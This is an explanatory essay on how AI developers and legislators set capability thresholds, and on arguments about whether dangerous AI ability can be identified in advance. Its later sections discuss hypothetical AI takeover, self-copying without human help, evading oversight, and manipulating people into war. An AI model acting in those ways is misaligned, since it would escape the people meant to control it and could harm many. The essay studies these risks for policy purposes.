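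Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks also include the expected harm, which depends on much more than the model. If companies that sell DNA screened their orders better, the expected harm would fall even if the model stayed the same. Including harm makes the threshold more relevant to safety but harder to test, because no experiment on a model can show how many people would try to misuse it. Google's earlier wording, which Karnofsky quotes, was about "significantly enabling a non-expert".

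The research thresholds look more exact because they contain numbers, but the numbers are far apart. In an example from Anthropic, a year of progress normally brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient, which together make training nine times as effective. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast, which in the same example is 9⁵, or about 59,000. The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI uses the pace of 2024, while Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

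Anthropic's threshold also requires a measure of overall progress, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary. The policy refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", and different measures of that can give different results. METR found in November that OpenAI's progress had recently sped up much more in pretraining loss than in its models' scores on Epoch's capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The pace has more than doubled on the first measure but may not have on the second. Thresholds for weapons don't have this problem, since a tester can study whether a model helps novices without knowing how capable it is in general.

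### Vague words and missing tests

A threshold can fail because its wording is vague, because nobody has a test for it, because the test is a poor proxy for the dangerous ability, or because the developer changes the threshold as its models approach it.

Some vague wording in OpenAI's framework survived a revision. In December 2024 Karnofsky criticised the framework's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". Four months later OpenAI rewrote the framework and replaced the phrase with "meaningful counterfactual assistance". "Counterfactual" makes clear that the comparison is with what someone could do without the model, but "meaningful" is no clearer than "meaningfully" was.

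Suppose a trial finds that 2% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks without a model and 6% complete them with it. The model's help could be called meaningful because the success rate tripled, or minor because the rate rose by only four percentage points and 94% of novices still fail. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't define how much help is meaningful. "Significantly" and "substantially" are just as vague, and the companies have no agreed test for any of these words. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

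Replacing a vague word with a number helps only if someone can measure the number. Anthropic defines a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a doubling of its pace. To know whether AI has caused that doubling, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which it can't observe. Timing researchers with and without a model would not be enough because, as Anthropic points out, doubling their productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. One likely reason is that experiments also need computing power. In its July revision, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

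Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports on individual models. A company that chooses its tests afterwards may choose better ones because it knows more by then, but it also has more freedom to choose tests that will rate its model as safe.

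Even a test that everyone accepts may measure the wrong thing. In 2024 the published frameworks relied on fairly easy tests, such as whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky noted that answering such questions is far short of being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may lack it too, so these tests became much less useful once models began to pass.

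### Thresholds that change as models approach

Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its policy, usually with reasons, so its threshold changes are the best documented of any developer's. The table shows the most relevant changes.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to survive and copy itself without human help would trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify those safeguards |
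| March 2025 | Split the threshold for AI research into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry | If only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace |
| April 2026 | Changed how to judge whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold | To match the original intention better |
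| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger more closely |
| July 2026 | Ruled that a constant or slowing pace of progress doesn't count as dramatic acceleration | A steady trend may simply continue instead of speeding up |

Suppose that AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Ideas are now harder to find, so the pace would have dropped to 5 points without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. Under the July revision, the model has not crossed the threshold by accelerating progress, because progress is no faster than before, even though AI is responsible for half of it.

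Anthropic's reason makes sense if the danger is runaway self-improvement, in which each advance makes the next one faster. But the revised threshold covers fewer situations. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with major omissions, and its remaining promises to delay development apply to models at this level too. A narrower threshold can postpone these obligations. The 2025 threshold for automating entry-level research would have given an earlier warning. The current policy has no equivalent, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add one.

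Anthropic probably did not make the revision only to avoid its own rule. A few months later, in November, it declared the research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The timing is still suspicious, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, were already past an early warning threshold.

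The February revision changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold, which probably matters more than any change of wording. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. The current version promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

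When OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, the company had never specified the safeguards that the threshold would require. Under its framework, it had to halt development until it specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the 2025 threshold almost word for word, and in September the company accepted that Astra had crossed it. In the weeks around the August announcement, OpenAI wrote stricter security rules and paused work on Astra that didn't meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then promised to revise the framework itself.

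Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework, which apply to less severe harm and therefore take effect earlier. One covers models that can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. An analysis called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new levels an improvement, but notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

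### The case for provisional thresholds

Developers have a good reason to publish thresholds before they can define them properly. Karnofsky thought that researching every threshold, test and safeguard thoroughly could take years, during which AI might become dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one of their original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Even a rough threshold can help with this, because a company that expects to need better security by the time it reaches the threshold has a reason to start early.

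Exact rules can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, partly because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the dangers. It later decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not warrant them. Its first policy also specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and required a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024 after finding that new research quickly made specific methods outdated and that the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

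These are good arguments for revising thresholds, but weaker ones for leaving them vague. A company can interpret "significantly" differently for each new model without anyone noticing. If an exact threshold turns out to be wrong, the company has to change it openly, which leaves a record of who changed it and why. Critics can examine Anthropic's July revision because the policy described "dramatic acceleration" in enough detail to make the change visible.

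It also matters who approves the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block a revision that would make its next model easier to release.

### Computing power in the law

Legislators wanted a measure they could define exactly and companies couldn't redefine, so several laws use the amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The laws use these thresholds to decide which models or developers have extra duties, such as assessing and reporting risks, and don't treat every model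 above them as dangerous.

Computing power is easy to estimate before training begins. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European line and below the American one. Regulators can apply this test without deciding what "significantly" means or persuading a model to do its best.

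The weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and co-founder, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it put no limits on its own research. Computing power is still essential, but much of it now goes into experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

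Anthropic's statement is strong evidence against using the 10²⁶ threshold to identify the most capable models. Anthropic may still be covered by the Californian law, because one model above the threshold makes its developer a "frontier developer", and McCandlish wrote "most" rather than "all". The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's legal total may exceed the figure for a single training run. But some of the law's duties apply only to models above the threshold, so a company could release a more capable model below it without taking on those duties.

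Any fixed compute threshold will become less strict as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At that rate, the change would offset only about two years of progress.

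The AI Act deals with this better, because the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it poses no such risk. Officials can therefore use computing power as a first filter and correct its mistakes by looking at what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with such laws, also depends on legal computing thresholds, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not.

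Official thresholds for dangerous abilities could replace this stand-in, but someone other than the developers would have to apply them. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' arguments for safety are good enough. It would also like countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that developers don't move to wherever the requirements are weakest. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies review the arguments voluntarily until governments can enforce such a system. These reviewers would face the same vague words and missing tests as the companies do now, but they would not be judging a model they wanted to release.

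## The argument that dangerous capability cannot be ruled out in advance

Anyone who sets a threshold, whether for perplexity, computing power or skill with viruses, treats the models below it as safe enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody knows enough to set one. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in the dark and fog. They write that it might be feasible to go right up to the edge if people understood exactly how intelligence works. Since nobody does, they want AI development to stop well short of it.

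Yudkowsky and Soares don't number their premises, but their argument, which others at MIRI share, comes down to this:

1. Nobody can tell before training a new model which specific abilities it will have.
2. No theory shows what a given level of ability would allow an AI to do in the world.
3. Ability may have critical points, where a small increase has an enormous effect.
4. A mistake could be irreversible, so nobody would get the chance to learn from it.

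Therefore nobody can name a level of ability in advance and know that AI systems at that level will be safe.

The conclusion that dangerous capability cannot be ruled out in advance doesn't depend on whether mistakes are irreversible, because irreversibility doesn't change how much we know. It does matter for deciding how to act when we don't know. The builders of early aircraft didn't know all the dangers either, but they could learn from crashes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect humanity to survive even unprecedented wars or attacks involving AI, but not to recover if AI systems take control permanently.

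### The pocket calculator

The conclusion could be read as the strong claim that nobody can know that a level of ability is safe, however low it is, or as the weaker claim that nobody can say where danger starts among systems about as capable as today's or more capable.

A pocket calculator is a counterexample to the strong claim. It is far better at arithmetic than any person, yet everyone rules out the possibility that it will harm humanity. None of the argument's four premises is true of a calculator. Engineers chose every operation it performs, so they know its abilities before they build it. It does nothing until someone presses the keys. A longer display only makes it more precise. If the design is faulty, the manufacturer can recall it.

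Old language models are also a problem for the strong claim, even if one excludes calculators for having no general ability. Nobody seriously expects GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep a story consistent for a page, to cause human extinction. There is good empirical evidence that it won't, since people have had years to misuse it and have caused no catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues make only the weak claim. Their proposed treaty would let people keep using current AI and let developers train new models with fewer than 10²² operations without approval or monitoring. Even the weak claim is a serious problem for companies' thresholds, because most of them concern abilities that today's models are approaching or have just reached.

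### What developers can predict

Developers can predict some properties of a model before they train it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that pretraining loss follows a regular curve even in models with only 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. Specific abilities are harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that performance scales reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. On some tasks an ability appears suddenly, and on others larger models do worse than smaller ones.

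They also rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. A developer who can forecast the next model's loss could therefore look at an existing model with that loss. But people worry about the first model to reach a new loss, and there is no earlier model with that loss to look at.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues on models that were the same size but started training from different random numbers. On many tasks, some of these models succeeded reliably and others failed completely, though larger models were more likely to succeed. In the paper's own experiments, with ten training runs at each of five sizes, abilities also appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments during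 training. The largest model in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the effect may be weaker in the models that matter most.

Some forecasts work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on tasks often follows a simple formula in controlled experiments, but that the formula frequently fails for models developers have trained in different ways. The premise is therefore true of many specific abilities, though not all. It also applies only before training, and a developer can still examine a finished model before releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is early enough, because an AI that can automate AI research could start a runaway process inside the laboratory.

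Even a complete list of a model's abilities would not show what it could achieve with them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. She points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. This is a reason to expect less from an AI slightly smarter than a person. It doesn't provide a general theory of what abilities can achieve, since it leaves open what many such systems could do together. Grace thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day human civilisations probably could take over.

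### Critical points

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain critical points with nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Suppose each neutron leads to k new ones on average. If k is less than 1, a single neutron starts a chain with a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and above 1 the reaction runs away. Going from 0.99 to 1.01 takes only a little more uranium, and the individual collisions are the same as before.

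Their evidence that intelligence can behave like this is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzee brains about 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Both brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module, but only humans have walked on the moon.

Fossils suggest that the human brain did not change suddenly. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that the growth was smooth, describing long periods with little change. On either account, brain volume grew only about fourfold in seven million years, from roughly 350 to 1,500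 millilitres.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) explain how expanding an existing capacity could produce a new ability. An animal that can hold four items in memory can recognise the pattern ABAB, but one that can hold only three can't, however long it practises. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children aged three to four learned the three-stage solution. The paper argues that greater information capacity accounts for language, mathematics and the other abilities that set humans apart.

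Culture is the main rival explanation. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems but much better on social ones. People learn from one another and add to what they have learned. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that researchers have found no such accumulation among chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean.

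If culture explains the human lead, an AI slightly smarter than a person would not have the advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees. AI models have learned from human writing from the start, so they may already have passed this critical point. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science might not be thresholds for AI, but they expect that something else, such as long-term memory, could be.

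Culture could also have a critical point. Richard Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected number of times people pass it on before someone gets it wrong. The formula is the same as for neutrons, and the number rises from 10 to 20. A society of slightly better learners can therefore be much more knowledgeable.

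Ngo wrote this while examining the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument. Christiano argued that a simple change could improve chimpanzees' technology enormously because evolution never selected them for making it. He argued that AI developers are unlikely to miss such a large improvement because they are always trying to make their models more useful. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made animals such as chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's reply needs both to be true, so on Ngo's rough numbers it has at most a 30% chance of being right, or 15% if the two are independent. As an example of people neglecting such an improvement, Ngo cites the years in which AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of all today's leading models.

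AI's history shows that a fourfold increase in size is not enough to produce anything like humanity's power over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases in a row, and none had that effect. The primate comparison makes critical points plausible, which is all the premise requires. But it is a single case from a very different process, so it can't show how likely critical points are in AI or where they would be.

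### Danger below human level

In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Karl von Wendt argues that the line between safe and dangerous AI must be somewhere below human level in most fields. He imagines an AI that is superhuman at strategy and persuasion and manipulates people into a nuclear war, even though it can't recognise images or control a robot. He also argues that an AI that matched people at solving problems in general would already far exceed them in memory, speed and access to data.

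Von Wendt would look instead at features of the AI that don't involve a comparison with people, such as how many fields it is competent in, how hard it is to understand, how much it knows about the world, and whether it keeps changing after training. Another is strategic awareness, meaning the AI takes into account that it is part of the world and that people could switch it off. He did not know how these features interact or whether any has an absolute threshold.

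In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón reached a similar conclusion under assumptions meant to favour sceptics. His imaginary AI can't improve itself much, invent radically new technology or manipulate people better than the best con artist. Its only advantages are speed, a perfect memory and superior planning, and someone has given it a harmful goal. He thought this would be enough to make the AI seriously dangerous, even if it couldn't write poetry or fold clothes.

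Reaching human level might not make an AI dangerous either. A commenter on von Wendt's post imagined a system that works only by predicting what a skilled person would do next and then doing it. Such a system could solve most problems as well as people do and might be no more dangerous than they are.

### Vague lines and hidden ones

A threshold can be hard to find because it is vague or because it is hidden. The number of grains that makes a heap of sand is vague. Someone who knew everything about the sand still couldn't say which grain turned it into a heap, because no single grain does. The weight that will break the ice on a particular lake is definite, but a person walking across doesn't know it.

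Von Wendt expects "gray areas" in which AI becomes increasingly dangerous, so his line between safe and dangerous AI is vague. The cliff that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is sharp but hidden. Research will never discover the exact position of a vague line, so regulators have to choose one, as they do with speed limits. Going slightly over it adds only slightly to the risk, whereas going slightly over a sharp line may be as bad as going far over. Research could in principle find a sharp line, but until it does, only a wide margin offers protection.

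Safe progress is also less reassuring when no one knows where the danger threshold lies. Suppose someone is certain that one of the next ten steps of AI progress will cross it and thinks each step equally likely to do so. The first step has a 10% chance of crossing it. If five steps go well, the sixth has a 20% chance, because only five steps remain. If the person instead starts with a 50% chance that none of the ten steps will cross it, five safe steps raise that chance to 67%, but the risk of the next step also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.

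The draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition is fairly clear, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets it. The draft therefore sets other limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

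Most such proposals limit computing power, but the limits differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil set the limit for their proposed international consortium at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would ban all training above 10²⁴, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and give this as a reason to set the limit low. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher likewise prefers stopping soon to continuing when nobody knows where the danger begins.

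### Whether the argument forbids too much

The argument applies only to technologies that could end humanity through a single mistake, and few inventions could. Nobody could foresee everything that electricity or the internet would lead to, but that ignorance alone was not a reason to forbid them. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence.

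Scientists have sometimes ruled out a catastrophe in advance. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. They relied on a theory of nuclear reactions, and AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model could do.

Lawyers and economists have a similar dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before they have proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes Castro and McLaughlin, who warn that policies based on the principle too often hinder innovation instead of balancing it against actual harms. Critics of precaution often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that doing nothing also carries risks, so a strict version of the principle would forbid every option. But Sunstein accepts "a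 large margin of safety" against catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine. His exception fits the argument about AI well, though it doesn't settle how large the margin should be.

A stronger objection is that failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely. The four premises are compatible with a 90% chance of catastrophe and with a one-in-a-million chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is likely, but mainly because they expect developers to fail to give superintelligent AI the intended goals. Grace finds existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but sees no way to conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

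Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Because the question assumed AI that capable, the answers are only weak evidence about the danger of the next model.

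### Whether there would be a warning

METR's time horizons have grown fairly steadily, which might let people see danger coming. Grace adds that feedback loops can be slow. Technology has long helped people improve technology without causing an explosion, so AI that improves AI need not cause one either.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of bacteria that double every hour. A colony that fills its dish at noon covered less than 2% of it at six that morning. The growth is regular, but anyone who waits until the colony is obvious has only a few hours left. Steady growth helps only if people recognise the danger and can respond in time.

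They also write that their prediction of catastrophe doesn't depend on critical points, only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people. That is consistent, but it doesn't support the argument about thresholds. If danger grew gradually and caused small accidents before large ones, developers could advance a step at a time and stop when the accidents became serious. The case for stopping far in advance therefore depends heavily on sudden jumps, very fast growth or dangers that stay hidden until it is too late.

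### Access and defences

How dangerous an AI is also depends on its surroundings. Ricón points out that an advanced AI in a small data centre deep in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little. Today it could rent computers anonymously and impersonate people on video calls. Grace adds that power also comes from money, allies and legal rights, which people may choose not to give to AI systems.

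Von Wendt deliberately left access off his list of dangerous features. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, because someone could connect it later, just as dynamite is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match. One commenter objected that dynamite has its explosive power from the start, whereas an AI acquires dangerous abilities through extensive contact with the outside world. Von Wendt answered that he hadn't meant dynamite as a model of how AI works.

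His point is sound for a finished model, since connecting one takes far less effort than training one. But defences can still help. Ricón thinks that making society more resilient might be easier than making AI share human goals, and some defences, such as better computer security, would help against AI systems of any ability. If the outcome depends on defences, naming a level of ability that is always safe becomes even harder, but governments can reduce the danger without first finding that level.

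### What waiting is worth

Whether to stop depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much waiting would reduce the risk, and what waiting would cost. Counting only lives, waiting is better when

p × r × N > C

where p is the chance of a catastrophe if development continues, r is the share of that risk that waiting removes, N is the number of people who would die, and C is the number who would die because of the delay.

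Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people and a ten-year halt would cut the risk in half. If new AI would have saved 5 million lives a year through better medicine, the halt would result in 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. At 40 million lives a year, it would result in 400 million.

| Chance of catastrophe without a halt | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Net effect if the halt costs 50 million lives | Net effect if the halt costs 400 million lives |
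|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 million | 360 million saved | 10 million saved |
| 1% | 41 million | 9 million lost | 359 million lost |
| 0.1% | 4.1 million | 46 million lost | 396 million lost |

The halt is worthwhile above a 1.2% chance of catastrophe in the cheaper case and above 9.8% in the more expensive one. If the halt removed only a tenth of the risk, because researchers made little progress on safety in those ten years, the thresholds would rise to 6.1% and 49%. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a halt at a much lower probability.

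In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the burden of such limits as small. They would make it illegal for a person to have more than eight unmonitored H100s, powerful AI chips from 2024, and note that nine would cost at least $270,000. They argue that setting the limit too low hampers a few people's projects, while setting it too high kills everyone. This comparison is persuasive for private chip collections, but they also want to ban research, which would have far greater downsides. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, harm to industry and financial markets, and some added risk of authoritarian rule among the downsides of their treaty, and they think a halt might have to last decades.

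The calculation also needs a value for p, which the four premises don't supply. One could instead ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favours a halt only if the halt's worst outcome is better than extinction, and a halt might lead to war if one country tried to stop another from breaking the ban.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, proposes an "Off Switch" that people who disagree about p could support. Governments would build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide but use them only if necessary. Someone who puts the risk at 1% today could favour this in case their estimate rises. Governments would still have to decide when to use the switch, and if the threshold is hidden, they might get no clear sign before an AI crosses it.

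## Is AI ability one-dimensional, and do equal steps mean equal gains?

Some of the disagreement about limits is about facts that researchers can check. A limit on one overall score makes sense only if models that do better on some tests usually do better on others too. A safety margin, such as stopping ten points below a level that might be dangerous, also requires ten points to represent about the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale.

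### One component behind many benchmarks

Researchers usually use principal component analysis to study whether AI ability is one-dimensional. The method takes a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. This sum is the first component. The second component accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on.

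If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r, then the first component's share of the variance (the total amount of difference between models) is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

where K is the number of benchmarks. With five benchmarks the share is 20% if they are unrelated and 90% if r is 0.875. On tests of people, psychologists typically find 40% to 60%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available, so most of the calculations use far fewer than 39 models. Eight benchmarks had enough results to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and postgraduate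 science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those models' scores on the five benchmarks.

Part of that figure reflects the passage of time. Shoe size is correlated with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow, and newer AI models are likewise better at nearly everything. To adjust for this, Krakauer calculated how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. A model that is unusually good at maths for its date also tends to be unusually good at science and programming. An earlier analysis of 591 models, which he cites, put the share at 66%.

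### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models with complete results | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

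His explanation is that until early 2024 every company used much the same approach, training larger models on more data, so all abilities rose together. Companies then began to specialise, for example in reasoning models or models that use tools.

The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked his other results by randomly shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in 5% of shuffles. It would reach 64% more often with only four models. He could not run this check on the last period, and he describes its result as provisional.

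The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more data, and it was slightly larger, from 92% to 77%, when he used all five benchmarks. But a ceiling effect could also have contributed, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. When most models are near the top of a benchmark, their scores differ little, and luck and faulty questions account for more of the remaining differences. Correlations then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

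Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others. After he subtracted the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this average. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general component, so each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. If five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their average correlation must be −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with postgraduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of abilities below the general one. However, a second component was not statistically reliable in any of the random-shuffle tests.

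### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker general factor from a wider range of tests, all from 2023 or later, including games, video and computer use. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. With dozens of benchmarks, the formula gives a share close to the average correlation, so the typical correlation is probably nearer 0.5 than Krakauer's 0.82. Both results can be right, because a general factor looks stronger when the tests are similar.

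Epoch's second component was borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at office tasks and using a computer, but relatively bad at vision and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

The large first component has two possible explanations. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it make their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look the same in either world. Epoch treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths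 as a result.

A limit on overall ability would be much more useful in the deep world, where a high general score is evidence that a model may also be strong at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, a general score is weak evidence about an ability that developers haven't worked on, and someone could train a model to be very good at one dangerous task without raising its general score much. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index despite being very capable in their own field.

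The ranking of the latest models depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Astra's own scores range from 164 in software to 170 in maths, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A single scale therefore ranks models released years apart much more reliably than models released around the same time.

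### Why people may not be on the same axis

Even a perfect general factor among AI models would not show that people belong on the same scale. The scores below are invented.

| Test-taker | Difficult arithmetic | Reading a clock face |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60 | 10 |
| Average model | 70 | 20 |
| Strong model | 80 | 30 |
| Weak person | 10 | 60 |
| Average person | 20 | 70 |
| Strong person | 30 | 80 |

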